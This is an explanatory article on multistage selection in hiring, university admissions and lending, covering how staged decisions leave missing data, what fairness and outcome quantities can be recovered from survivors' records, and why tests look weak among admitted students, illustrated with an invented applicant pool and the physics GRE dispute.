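# Selection in stages: missing features and group fairness in hiring, admissions and lending

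## How selection in stages works and what it leaves on record

Employers, universities and lenders all use multistage selection to choose a few people from many applicants over several rounds, or stages. At each stage, the selector rejects some applicants and then gathers new information about the rest, called survivors. The selector has early features, such as a résumé or an application form, for every applicant, but has later features, such as an interview grade, only for those who got that far. The outcome the selector wants to predict, such as good work, a degree or a repaid loan, usually becomes known only for the people finally chosen.

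Selection in stages leaves full records on the people chosen but little information about those refused early. Employers and lenders nevertheless train prediction software on these records, researchers use them to judge whether a test works, and auditors use them to check whether a process treats groups alike.

### Hiring

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes in detail how one Fortune 500 company in the United States recruits for consulting, financial analysis and data science. About 200 people apply for each opening by submitting résumés through an online portal. Recruiters from the human resources department decide whom to interview based on those submissions alone. Applicants who pass get a first interview, often built around a hypothetical business problem. Those who do well come in for further interviews with the people they would work under. The hiring team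 then grades each candidate on a fixed rubric and votes on whether to make an offer.

Between January 2016 and April 2019 the company received 88,666 applications. It interviewed 5.4% of the applicants, made offers to 1.1% and hired 0.6%, or about 500 people. The steep early cut is typical. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) reports that an average posting at eight US technology companies drew 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screen, 7 passed a first interview and 2 got offers.

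Li and colleagues have every applicant's education, work history, referral status, race and gender. They can observe whether an applicant could have won an offer only for the 4,800 or so whom the company interviewed, and they have job ratings and promotions for only a small subset of those hired. They therefore measure an applicant's quality as the chance that the company would hire that person after an interview. That is a reasonable stand-in, but it measures the company's judgement of the applicant rather than performance in the job.

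Other employers put tests between the application and the interview. The UK civil service's fast stream, a development programme for graduates, starts with two online tests, according to the Institute for Government's *Civil service fast stream*. Applicants who pass go on to a half-day online assessment centre with a written exercise, a communication exercise and a conversation about personal development. Most schemes then add a final selection board. In the 2024–25 cycle, 72,691 people applied and the programme recommended 754 for appointment, about 1%. Employers can also weigh a test alongside the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a field experiment with 70,000 applicants, recruiters based their decisions on both interview performance and a standardized test.

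The University of Michigan's *Recruiting & Hiring Data* includes items that the university collects late in the hiring process, and only for the select external candidates on whom it runs background checks. The Brookings brief *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* also describes sourcing, a stage before screening in which the employer attracts or assembles its pool of candidates. People whom sourcing never reached do not appear in the employer's applicant records.

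### University admission

Selection at Oxford starts with the application file. St Stephen's House's *ROPA Applicants Prospective students*, a data register from one of the university's halls, lists education and employment history, predicted grades, a personal statement, references and any submitted written work. Many courses also require an admissions test. Tutors read the files and draw up a shortlist, and only shortlisted applicants get an interview score. The University of Oxford's *Guidelines on the retention of student data and records* (2022) list interview and test scores among the material panels use to decide.

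The University of Oxford's *Annual Admissions Statistical Report* (2025) records 23,061 applications, 3,793 offers and 3,245 admitted students for 2024. Roughly 550 offers did not lead to a place because the applicant went elsewhere or missed the required grades. *Oxford Interview Rates*, a guide from the commercial tutoring company UniAdmissions, reports that Oxford interviewed 39,294 people out of 69,601 applications over 2023–2025. If that is right, Oxford has an interview score for more than half of its applicants, while the company that Li and colleagues studied had one for about a twentieth.

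Some groups of applicants are shortlisted far less often than average. St Hilda's College, Oxford, has published figures on applications for mathematics and its joint courses in the 2025/26 cycle. Of 1,535 applicants taking A-levels (the usual school-leaving exams) in the UK, 49 were not taking Further Mathematics as a full A-level, and fewer than 3 of those 49 were shortlisted. Oxford may be right to reject such applicants, but its interview records for that cycle contain almost no evidence that could show otherwise.

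Institutions may also delete rejected applicants' files before they know how the selected applicants did. St Stephen's House keeps unsuccessful applicants' data for 12 months after the application cycle ends, but a bachelor's degree takes at least three years. By the time the students it admitted have graduated, the hall no longer has the files of the people it refused, so it cannot compare the two groups. Employers also decide how long to keep applicants' files, subject to any legal minimum.

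### Lending

A consumer loan tends to have more steps than a job application, and the borrower controls some of them. It often begins with an enquiry, in which someone gives an amount, a purpose and perhaps an income. Many people stop there. A full application adds personal and financial details, and the lender normally looks up the applicant's credit history. If the application looks acceptable, the lender asks for documents such as payslips or bank statements, checks them against the form, and then approves or refuses the loan. An approved applicant still has to accept the terms, and may have found a better rate elsewhere. Repayment, the outcome, follows over months or years.

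A lender's records on an applicant depend on the stage at which the applicant leaves the process. If the lender refuses someone on the application, it has the form and a credit history. If the applicant fails the document check, or is approved and then declines the loan, it also has the documents. The lender does not learn how any of these applicants would have repaid.

The datasets available to researchers can contain less than the lender's own files. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that the German credit dataset, a standard test case in fairness research, contains only borrowers whose loans the bank approved. They distinguish datasets that lack only the outcomes of rejected people from datasets that lack the rejected people altogether, and treat the second kind of gap as the bigger problem. Researchers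 can count and describe the rejected applicants in the company's hiring data, but they can't tell from the German credit data how many people were rejected.

### Why selectors work in stages

Information from later stages takes more time to collect. Li and colleagues say the company rejected 95% of applicants on the résumé because interviews take employees away from other work. Even after that cut, 90% of its interviews ended without a hire. Reading a résumé is much quicker. Li and colleagues cite a study of hiring for software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each one.

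USA Staffing's *Multiple Hurdles Guide* (2025), written for US government agencies that use a common hiring system, gives a rule of thumb that the assessments needing the least money and time generally go first and the most expensive go last. Anyone below the cutpoint at one hurdle takes no further assessments. The guide distinguishes a passing score, which marks the minimum proficiency the job requires, from a hurdle cutpoint, which can depend simply on how many people the next stage has room for. An agency may move a cutpoint of this second kind after applications have come in. A rejection at such a cutpoint may therefore reflect only limited interview slots, not an inability to do the job.

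The order of stages can change when costs change. Personnel researchers have long rated structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, among the best available predictors of job performance, but they were too expensive to use for more than a handful of finalists. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested using an AI system to conduct such interviews near the start. In their first experiment, all 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview, and the researchers randomized whether each applicant's recruiter saw the resulting report. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiter had shortlisted whom then interviewed the finalists. The manager passed 46% of those shortlisted with the report and 29% of those shortlisted without it. The standard error on the gap is 8.5 percentage points, so its size is rather uncertain.

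Their second experiment used the AI interview in a live hiring process with 34,493 applications. Only about a quarter of the people invited completed it. The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes of the applicant's time but no longer takes the employer's. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) adds that a one-hour interview can take more than an hour from an engineer's work, because it breaks up a demanding morning or afternoon.

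Some gaps in the records come from applicants dropping out rather than being rejected, and early features may do little to explain who leaves. Aka and colleagues found that résumé quality, education, experience and gender together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. They suspect that motivation plays a role, because five months later, people who had completed the interview, including those who failed it, were more likely to report a new job than people who had not completed it.

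### Precision and two measures of fairness

To state a selector's goal precisely, let S = 1 for a person whom the selector finally chooses and S = 0 for anyone else. Let Y = 1 for a person who would turn out well if chosen and Y = 0 for one who would not. Let G be the person's group. P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is the share of chosen people who turn out well. The definitions below follow *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019).

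- Precision is the share of selected people who turn out well: P(Y = 1 | S = 1).
- Demographic parity holds when the selector chooses the same share of each group: P(S = 1 | G = A) = P(S = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity holds when the selector chooses the same share of each group among the people who would turn out well: P(S = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Precision may look like an arbitrary choice of target. Emelianov and colleagues defend it with a bank that takes application forms from everyone, interviews some, and then makes a fixed number of loans, n. If a repaid loan earns the bank c and a bad one costs it d, its profit is

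n × [c × precision − d × (1 − precision)].

With n, c and d fixed, the bank can increase its profit only by raising precision. It breaks even when precision equals d / (c + d), so if a default costs four times what a good loan earns, more than 80% of borrowers have to repay for the bank to make a profit. Emelianov and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed number of places, the rule with the highest precision has the highest overall accuracy and picks the largest share of the good applicants.

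The three measures require different data. Precision requires outcomes for the people selected, which the selector will eventually have. Demographic parity requires only the number of applicants and selected people in each group. The fast stream figures allow a rough check of parity. Minority ethnic candidates made up 43.3% of applicants in 2024–25 and 28.2% of successful candidates. Taken at face value, those shares imply a success rate of about 0.7% for them and 1.3% for everyone else, which is far from parity. Equal opportunity is much harder to check because it requires knowing how many people in each group would have done well, including those the selector turned away.

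### An invented applicant pool

In real data, nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. All the calculations that follow therefore use the invented pool below, which specifies how each applicant would do if accepted.

Groups A and B have 10,000 applicants each, of whom 4,000 in A and 2,000 in B have strong résumés. Of applicants with strong résumés, 60% would interview well, compared with 30% of those with weak résumés. The chance of success in the job is 0.8 for a strong résumé and a good interview, 0.7 for a weak résumé and a good interview, 0.5 for a strong résumé and a poor interview, and 0.3 for a weak résumé and a poor interview. The employer applies the same rules to both groups. It passes 90% of strong résumés and 20% of weak ones, then hires 75% of the people who interview well and 25% of those who interview poorly.

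In the table, italics mark the numbers that the employer never sees.

| Group | Résumé, interview | Applicants | Interviewed | Hired | Hired and successful | Would succeed if hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong, good | *2,400* | 2,160 | 1,620 | 1,296 | *1,920* |
| A | Strong, poor | *1,600* | 1,440 | 360 | 180 | *800* |
| A | Weak, good | *1,800* | 360 | 270 | 189 | *1,260* |
| A | Weak, poor | *4,200* | 840 | 210 | 63 | *1,260* |
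| A | All | 10,000 | 4,800 | 2,460 | 1,728 | *5,240* |
| B | Strong, good | *1,200* | 1,080 | 810 | 648 | *960* |
| B | Strong, poor | *800* | 720 | 180 | 90 | *400* |
| B | Weak, good | *2,400* | 480 | 360 | 252 | *1,680* |
| B | Weak, poor | *5,600* | 1,120 | 280 | 84 | *1,680* |
| B | All | 10,000 | 3,400 | 1,630 | 1,074 | *4,720* |

The employer knows that A sent in 4,000 strong résumés and 6,000 weak ones. It interviewed only some of these applicants, so it cannot split either number into people who would interview well and people who would not. It cannot fill in any of the last column.

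Precision is 70.2% in group A (1,728 of 2,460) and 65.9% in group B. The employer hires 24.6% of A and 16.3% of B, so demographic parity fails. Among people who would succeed, the employer hires 33.0% in A (1,728 of 5,240) and 22.8% in B (1,074 of 4,720), so equal opportunity fails too. These gaps arise even though the employer applies no harsher rule to B, because a smaller share of résumés are strong in B and the first stage relies heavily on résumés.

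Hiring decisions can also satisfy one fairness measure and fail the other. If the employer hired exactly the people who would succeed, it would satisfy equal opportunity by taking 100% of the good applicants in each group, but it would fail demographic parity because it would hire 52.4% of A and 47.2% of B.

The employer's worst mistake in this pool is rejecting applicants with weak résumés who would interview well. Their chance of success is 0.7, higher than that of applicants with strong résumés who interview poorly, but the employer rejects 80% of them without an interview, or 1,440 people in A and 1,920 in B. Its files don't distinguish them from the other applicants with weak résumés.

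Sorting the same applicants by where they left the process gives the shape of the employer's records:

| What happened | Group A | Group B | Résumé | Interview | Job success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected on the résumé | 5,200 | 6,600 | Known | Never seen | Never seen |
| Rejected after the interview | 2,340 | 1,770 | Known | Known | Never seen |
| Hired | 2,460 | 1,630 | Known | Known | Known |

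Selection in stages produces what statisticians call monotone missingness, in which a person whose record lacks data from one stage also lacks data from every later stage. Job success is a selective label, an outcome that exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. The employer has interview grades for 8,200 of its 20,000 applicants and job outcomes for 4,090. Interview grades are missing for 52% of group A and 66% of group B.

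## What the records of survivors can and cannot reveal

The employer in the invented pool has interview grades for 41% of its 20,000 applicants and job outcomes for 20%. It can correctly estimate some facts about the whole pool from these records, but it could not estimate others even with a million more records of the same kind, because the reason data are missing matters more than the amount missing.

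### Four kinds of gap

Monotone missingness, in which each record stops at some stage and holds nothing from later ones, also occurs outside selection. *Monotone Missing Data* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2024) gives the example of a household survey in which a record that lacks the number of someone's children also lacks the children's ages. The pattern shows where each record stops, but not why.

In the selective labels problem, only outcomes are missing, and a single decision is enough to cause it. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) treats staged processes, or funnels, as a variant of this problem with several decisions in a row. In one of its examples, doctors learn a biopsy result only for patients who got through every earlier step.

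Analysts sometimes fill this gap by counting everyone without a good outcome as a failure. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns against this in recruiting data, where an outcome nobody could have observed should count as missing. In group A, this mistake would give a success rate of 17.3% (1,728 successful hires among 10,000 applicants), although 52.4% of applicants would succeed if hired.

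Some datasets contain no records of rejected applicants. The German credit dataset is one example, and the Oxford hall's files are another once the hall has deleted those records.

Some information never enters a file. Goel and colleagues use "unobserved" for features that nobody measured and "missing" for measured features whose values are absent from some rows. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found both unrecorded reasons and missing outcomes in the same seven-stage process. Analysts settle the final shortlist without a formal protocol and do not record why they include or exclude anyone, so an auditor can see who made the shortlist but cannot reconstruct the reasons. The agency then passes the list to the employer and does not systematically collect what happens next.

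### Missing at random and missing not at random

Data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing depends only on information in the person's record. Despite the name, the gaps can be highly systematic. The invented employer's data are missing at random because the employer decides whom to interview by the résumé alone, regardless of the grade the applicant would have got, and then hires on the interview grade, regardless of how the person would later perform. Interview grades are missing far more often for weak résumés, but among people with the same résumé they are missing by chance.

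Data are missing not at random when whether a value is missing also depends on something absent from the record. Suppose the recruiter phones applicants' former managers, keeps no notes, and passes the applicants whom the managers praise. Among people with the same résumé, those who would interview well are then more likely to get an interview. The interview grades on file will overstate how well people with that résumé would do on average, and this bias can't be detected from the file.

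Applicants can cause the same problem by dropping out. In Aka and colleagues' live hiring experiment, people who completed the AI interview had résumé scores only 1.41 points higher than people who did not, while the candidates recruiters selected scored 10.7 points higher than those they passed over. The researchers suspect that people who completed the interview and people who dropped out differed in motivation. If so, an analyst could not correct for the dropouts with résumé data.

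Two definitions of "missing at random" can classify staged data differently. Donald Rubin's original definition, from 1976, lets missingness depend on anything recorded for that person. Mohan and Pearl (2021), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, use a stricter version in which missingness may depend only on variables recorded for everybody. The invented employer hires on the interview grade, which exists for only some applicants, so its data are missing at random by Rubin's definition but not by the stricter one. Mohan and Pearl think that researchers can rarely justify Rubin's condition where theirs fails. Selection in stages looks like a common exception, and *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) classifies monotone gaps of this kind as missing at random.

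### What makes a quantity recoverable

A quantity is recoverable, under stated assumptions about why data are missing, if some method would converge on its true value as the number of incomplete records grew. Mohan (2021), in *Causal Graphs for Missing Data*, gives an example of an unrecoverable quantity. A variable equals 0 in 30% of records and 1 in 50%, and is missing in the other 20%. The true share of zeros is 30% if only ones go missing, and 50% if only zeros do. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and more records would not help to choose between them.

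The matter would be settled if we could assume that the variable did not affect whether its own value was recorded. Mohan shows that nobody can test this assumption from the records, because any such dataset could have come from a population in which it holds. An employer therefore can't use its own files to prove that its recruiters acted only on what is in them, and has to know how the recruiters worked.

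In such a case, a related variable recorded for everyone can sometimes help recover the missing information. Mohan and Pearl consider people who withhold their income because of its size, but whose work experience is always recorded. Suppose 80% of the high earners who report their income have enough experience, compared with 30% of the low earners who report it and 50% of everyone. If experience affects disclosure only through income, the share p of high earners in the whole group must satisfy 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 40%.

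### Automated, human and machine-aided decisions

Goel and colleagues work out what can be recovered from the data left by different kinds of past decision. They draw each process as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. X is a person's features, G is the person's group, Y is the outcome and D is the past decision. D is also the missingness variable, because the person's whole row is in the data if D = 1 and absent if D = 0.

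The analyst then asks whether D and Y are still connected among people with the same X and G. If they are not, selected people turn out just as rejected people with the same features would have, and

P(Y | X, G, D = 1) = P(Y | X, G).

The selector wants to know the right side and can get the left side from the records. One checks whether D and Y are connected by tracing every path between them in the graph. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path if the variable is a link in a causal chain or a common cause. If the variable is a collider, meaning that two arrows on the path run into it, holding it fixed opens the path instead.

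Suppose software approves loans using an applicant's features X and perhaps group G, and X also affects repayment Y. Every path from the decision D to Y passes through X, so holding X fixed blocks them all. P(Y | X) and P(Y | X, G) can therefore both be recovered from the borrowers' rows alone (Proposition 2). This holds even if the past decisions were unfair. If the software had turned away most of one group, there would be fewer rows for that group, but the repayment rate for each kind of applicant could still be estimated correctly.

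P(X), the mix of features among all applicants, cannot be recovered from survivors' records, because X helps determine which applicants survive. Suppose the invented employer kept only the files of its 2,460 hires in group A, of whom 1,980 had strong résumés. Its real pool had 4,000 strong résumés and 6,000 weak ones. But an employer that hired half the strong applicants and half the weak ones from a pool of 3,960 strong and 960 weak would hold the same set of files. The files are therefore consistent with a pool in which 40% of résumés are strong and one in which 80% are. This problem arises because the other files were deleted, and an employer that keeps every résumé can count them.

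Proposition 3 covers a process in which group also affects the outcome directly, for instance because managers treat some people worse after hiring them. P(Y | X, G) is still recoverable. The obvious estimate of P(Y | X) pools the groups, and it can be wrong because the hires can contain the groups in different proportions from the applicants. Goel and colleagues leave open whether another estimate would work. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves that P(Y | X) is recoverable from the selected people's records alone if and only if selection and Y are independent given X. They are not independent here, so no estimate can recover P(Y | X) without further data or assumptions. A selector who knows the group make-up of all applicants with each X can recover it by averaging the group-specific rates in those proportions.

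Human decisions often rest on features that nobody recorded. Goel and colleagues borrow the example of a judge who notices whether a defendant's family has come to court. Proposition 4 separates two possibilities:

- The unrecorded feature affects the outcome only through recorded ones. A recruiter might favour applicants from rich families, and family money might help in the job only by way of the schooling listed on the résumé. P(Y | X, G) is still recoverable.
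- The unrecorded feature affects the outcome directly. If family support itself keeps people out of trouble and judges release defendants who have it, released defendants will do better than detained ones with identical files would have done. P(Y | X, G) is not recoverable.

Proposition 5 adds a software recommendation that the human sees before deciding. The conclusions stay the same, and P(X) still cannot be recovered from the survivors' records. A recruiter who can override a score for unrecorded reasons creates the same difficulty as one who has no score.

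In hiring, a direct effect seems more likely. Recruiters act on impressions because they believe impressions predict performance beyond what the résumé shows. If they are even partly right, the records of the people they chose overstate how well applicants with the same résumés would perform on average.

### When ability causes the features

In the graphs so far, the features cause the outcome. With test scores, it is often more natural to treat skill as the cause of the score. Goel and colleagues point out that the favourable half of Proposition 4 no longer holds when the arrow runs from outcome to feature, and a small example shows why.

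Suppose that of 100 applicants, 25 are both skilled and coached for the test, 25 are only skilled, 25 are only coached, and 25 are neither. Anyone who is skilled or coached gets a high score, so there are 75 high scorers, of whom 50 (67%) are skilled. If the recruiter likes the polish that coaching gives and hires the 50 coached high scorers, only 25 of those hired are skilled. The employer's records would then show a 50% success rate for high scorers, although the true rate among all high scorers is 67%.

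Coaching has no effect on skill in this example, but it can raise an applicant's score, so a high score is weaker evidence of skill when the applicant was coached. The score is a collider, and comparing people with equal scores creates a link between coaching and skill. Software that used only the score and the group would avoid the error, because it could not act on coaching that is not in the file.

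### Testing Proposition 6

Proposition 6 deals with two stages, with early features X1, later features X2, and decisions D1 and D2. Goel and colleagues conclude that P(Y | X1, X2) and P(Y | X1) are both recoverable, but the joint distribution P(X1, X2) is not.

The claim about P(Y | X1) looks doubtful, because D2 depends on X2 and X2 affects Y. In group A, 2,720 of the 4,000 applicants with strong résumés (68%) would succeed. The employer hired 1,980 of the 4,000, and 1,476 of those hires (74.5%) succeeded. The interview accounts for the difference, since 60% of applicants with strong résumés would interview well, but 81.8% of those hired did.

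The proof is in the authors' supplement, and it does not use the hires' overall success rate. Goel and colleagues split the quantity up:

P(Y | X1) = Σ P(Y | X1, X2) × P(X2 | X1), summed over the values of X2.

P(Y | X1, X2) is estimated from the people finally selected, since D2 is independent of Y once X1 and X2 are fixed. P(X2 | X1) is estimated from everyone who passed the first stage, since D1 is independent of X2 once X1 is fixed. In group A, hires with strong résumés succeeded 80% of the time after a good interview (1,296 of 1,620) and 50% of the time after a poor one (180 of 360). Of the 3,600 people with strong résumés whom the employer interviewed, 2,160 (60%) did well in the interview. Weighting the two success rates by the share of people with each interview result gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, which is the true success rate for people with strong résumés.

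This works only if the employer kept the interview grades of people it rejected after the interview. The table shows the results from group A's records with and without those grades.

| Interview grades kept for | Strong résumés: share interviewing well | Strong résumés: estimated success | Weak résumés: share interviewing well | Weak résumés: estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 60% | 68% | 30% | 42% |
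| Hires only | 81.8% | 74.5% | 56.3% | 52.5% |

No other calculation can get from the hires' files to 68%. A second employer could also interview 3,600 people with strong résumés, 81.8% of whom do well, but ignore the grades and hire 55% of them by lottery. It would end up with the same 1,980 files, but the correct answer for its applicants would be 74.5%. The general reason, given by the theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, is that final selection and Y are not independent given X1.

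The proof of Proposition 6 assumes that X2 is on file for everyone who passed the first stage, but the main text of Goel and colleagues' paper says that the features from both stages are typically recorded only for people who passed the second. The proposition is right about P(Y | X1) if the proof's assumption holds, and wrong if the records were kept as the main text describes. Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data*, say that their method differs from that of Goel and colleagues partly because theirs does not assume outcome labels for the people selected at every stage. The proof of Proposition 6 doesn't assume them either, since it needs outcomes only for the people finally selected.

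The negative part of the proposition also depends on what the selector deletes. P(X1, X2) is out of reach because D1 removes the early features of rejected people along with everything else. Bolouri (2026), in *Efficient estimation and the cost of complete-case coarsening under monotone sequential MAR*, proves a more favourable result for data in which two ordered variables have gaps and the rest is complete. Applied to an employer that keeps every résumé, the result is

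P(X1, X2, Y) = P(X1) × P(X2 | X1, interviewed) × P(Y | X1, X2, hired).

The invented employer can therefore estimate numbers that it never sees. It can infer that 2,400 of group A's 4,000 strong-résumé applicants would interview well. It can also infer the total needed for an equal-opportunity check, which is the number of people in the group who would succeed if hired. That total is 5,240, the sum of 68% of the 4,000 applicants with strong résumés and 42% of the 6,000 with weak ones.

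An analyst who keeps only complete records loses this advantage. Bolouri shows that this can leave a lasting bias when later missingness depends on the intermediate variable, as hiring depends on the interview grade. *Emputation* (2026), a paper on filling in missing values, presents the same choice as two rules. To estimate how a rejected applicant with a strong résumé would have interviewed, the complete-case rule uses only the hires and gives an 81.8% chance of a good grade, while the available-case rule uses everyone with a grade and gives 60%. Under monotone missingness, the available-case rule is equivalent to assuming that the data are missing at random.

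The monotone pattern helps somewhat. If gaps were scattered, some people could have a job outcome but no interview grade, and nobody could tell how their unseen grades had affected whether their outcomes were on file. A strict sequence rules out such cases, since nobody gets hired without an interview. Tikka and Karvanen prove that a monotone pattern can make the full distribution recoverable where scattered gaps would not. They also prove that it can prevent recovery that scattered gaps would allow, when a variable affects its own missingness through another variable.

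### Overlap and strict cut-offs

All these methods need overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant had some chance of passing each stage. Mohan and Pearl, whose theorems Goel and colleagues apply, build a version of it into their definition of recoverability. Jia and colleagues state it separately from their assumption that selectors acted only on recorded features. If the invented employer stopped interviewing people with weak résumés, it would have neither grades nor outcomes for 6,000 applicants in group A. It could extrapolate from the strong résumés, but it would have no evidence to check the guess against, and it could not recover the 42% however many years of records it collected.

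Overlap can also be too small to be useful. If the employer interviewed 1% of group A's weak résumés instead of 20%, it would see 60 of these applicants and hire about 24. It could still recover the 42% figure in principle, but with a standard error of roughly 11 percentage points. Bolouri gives the same warning about cases where the chance of observation is above zero but very small.

A strict early stage accounts for most of the missing outcomes. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, multiplies the chances of passing each stage to find how likely a candidate is to have a known outcome. In hiring, a weak résumé in group A has a 20% chance of an interview and then, on average, a 40% chance of a job, so 8% of these résumés lead to a known outcome. Hiring everyone interviewed would raise that share only to 20%.

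When few people with similar résumés get interviews (thin overlap), the recruiter's unrecorded reasons for choosing them can also bias the estimates more. Suppose the analyst still trusts the success rates for each combination of résumé and interview grade, but no longer assumes that the recruiter chose at random among similar résumés. In group A, 400 people with strong résumés got no interview. The true success rate for strong résumés is 66.2% if all of them would have interviewed badly, and 69.2% if all would have interviewed well. For weak résumés, where 4,800 people got no interview, the range is 32.4% to 64.4%.

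Goel and colleagues argue that missing data are easier to handle after fully automated decisions than after human ones. Automation does avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons, provided the selector stores everything the software used. But automated rules often use a fixed cut-off, which gives everyone below it no chance of selection. P(Y | X) is then recoverable only above the cut-off, while a selector considering a lower cut-off needs to know P(Y | X) below the current one. Goel and colleagues used such a threshold to create the missing data in their own experiments. Human recruiters often disagree about similar applicants, which produces overlap, meaning that some of those applicants are selected and others are rejected, but the recruiters may disagree for reasons that nobody wrote down.

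A cut-off that changes from year to year gives some evidence about applicants whom a higher cut-off would have excluded. A US agency that sets its cut-off by the number of interview slots will pass some people in a quiet year whom it would reject in a busy one. By pooling several years of records, it can learn about applicants with scores down to the lowest cut-off it used, as long as the applicants and the jobs stayed much the same. To learn about people below that, it would have to pass some of them deliberately, for example by choosing a few at random and recording each person's chance of being chosen.

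## Why tests and grades look weak among admitted students

Universities and employers often judge a test by how closely its scores track later grades or job ratings. But they have those outcomes only for the people they chose, usually based partly on the test. Among those people, a useful test can look nearly worthless for two reasons.

Tests and grades look weak among admitted students for two reasons. The first is range restriction. Admitted students have similar scores, so the small differences between those scores explain little of the difference in later outcomes. The second is selection on several merits. Students admitted despite a low score usually had some other strength, which keeps helping them after admission. The standard correction for range restriction does not undo this second effect, and it exaggerates how good a test is when used where it doesn't apply.

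### Range restriction

A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities move together. It depends on who is in the sample as well as on the test. Suppose every 100 extra points on an admissions test go with 0.1 more grade points in college, at every score level. The slope is then the same among the top tenth of applicants as among all applicants. But the top tenth differ little in their scores, while effort, health and choice of courses still affect their grades as much as anyone's, so the correlation among them is lower. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) makes the same point, that selecting people directly on a test distorts the test's correlation with the outcome but not the regression slope.

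The usual correction is known as Thorndike's Case II. Let r be the correlation among the people selected, and let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those selected. The estimated correlation among applicants is

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

The formula follows from the constant slope. Among the people selected, the ratio of explained to unexplained variation in the outcome is r² / (1 − r²), where r is the observed correlation. If scores are spread U times as widely among applicants, the explained part is multiplied by U² and the unexplained part stays the same. With an observed correlation of 0.25, the ratio is 0.067. If U is 1.5, the ratio among applicants is 0.15, and their correlation, R, is the square root of 0.15 / 1.15, or about 0.36.

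This works if the slope is the same at all scores, including those at which everyone was refused, and if outcomes scatter equally widely around the line at every score. The selector must also have chosen on the score alone, or on other things that don't help predict the outcome once the score is known. Finally, the analyst needs the spread of scores among applicants, which is lost if the selector deleted the files.

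Selection in stages usually breaks the condition that applicants are chosen on the score alone. In group A of the invented pool, the correlation between having a strong résumé and succeeding in the job is 0.26 among all applicants and 0.19 among those hired. Résumés vary 1.24 times as much among applicants as among hires, so the Case II correction raises 0.19 to 0.23, still below 0.26. The correction would have given 0.26 if the employer had hired everyone it interviewed. It falls short because the employer also selected on the interview, and hires with weak résumés had interviewed well more often than other applicants with weak résumés. According to Oh and colleagues, the traditional corrections do not directly apply to selection by multiple hurdles, and work on the problem is long overdue.

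### Selection on several merits

Suppose half of 100 applicants have strong test scores, half have strong letters of recommendation, and the two are unrelated. Then 25 are strong on both, 25 only on the test, 25 only on letters, and 25 on neither. If a university rejects only the last group, every admitted student with a weak score has strong letters, compared with half of those with a strong score.

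The correlation between scores and letters is zero among applicants but −0.5 among the 75 admitted. Two-thirds of those admitted have strong scores, two-thirds have strong letters and one-third have both, so the covariance is 1/3 − (2/3)² = −1/9. Scores and letters each have a variance of 2/9, so the correlation is (−1/9) / (2/9) = −0.5.

Now suppose that an applicant with a weak score and weak letters would have a 40% chance of graduating, and that a strong score and strong letters each add 20 percentage points. Among all applicants, 70% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers would graduate. Among admitted students, the figures are 70% and 60%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the chance for an applicant weak on both were 20% and strong letters added 50 points, 65% of admitted high scorers would graduate, compared with 70% of admitted low scorers, even though a strong score would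 still raise any applicant's chance by 20 points.

Range restriction alone would have left the gap at 20 points. The Case II correction can't fix this kind of distortion, and it makes the error larger where the correlation has turned negative. Comparing admitted students whose letters are equally strong does work. In the first version of the example, 80% of those with strong scores and strong letters graduate, compared with 60% of those with strong letters alone, which is the full 20-point gap. But the analyst needs a record of the letters, or of whatever else impressed the committee.

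*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) simulated admissions under several rules, including plain cut-offs and committees that weighted their criteria wrongly. Both range restriction and bad weighting could produce spuriously low or even negative correlations between a criterion and later performance. The correlation of −0.5 doesn't depend on sorting people into strong and weak. If two independent merits each follow a bell curve and a university admits everyone whose total is above average, the two merits correlate at −0.47 among those admitted. A dispute about admission to physics doctorates is largely about the effects of this kind of selection.

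### The dispute over the GRE in physics

Many US doctoral programs have asked applicants for scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which has general Quantitative and Verbal sections and a separate Physics test. *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019) examined whether those scores predict who finishes. The study covered 3,962 students who entered 24 programs between 2000 and 2010, about 13% of all entrants to US physics doctorates in those years. It had outcomes only for students who enrolled, not for rejected applicants.

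They modelled the odds of finishing as a function of undergraduate grades, the three GRE scores, race, gender, citizenship and the program's rank, grouped into three tiers. Among US students, each extra point of undergraduate grade average multiplied the odds by 1.8. The Quantitative score had a statistically significant relationship with finishing in two of four samples, and the Physics and Verbal scores had none in any sample. A US student at the 90th percentile on the Physics test was about 7 percentage points more likely to finish than one at the 10th. On the Quantitative test, the gap was 12 points for women and 9 for men, although the abstract gives it as less than 10%.

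Miller and colleagues also looked at the effect of score cut-offs. About a quarter of physics programs advertised a minimum Physics score of around 700. Women were 20% of US test takers but 11% of those above 700, and the share of Black test takers fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. If the scores don't predict who will finish, a cut-off greatly reduces these groups' shares for no benefit, so the case against it depends heavily on the null result.

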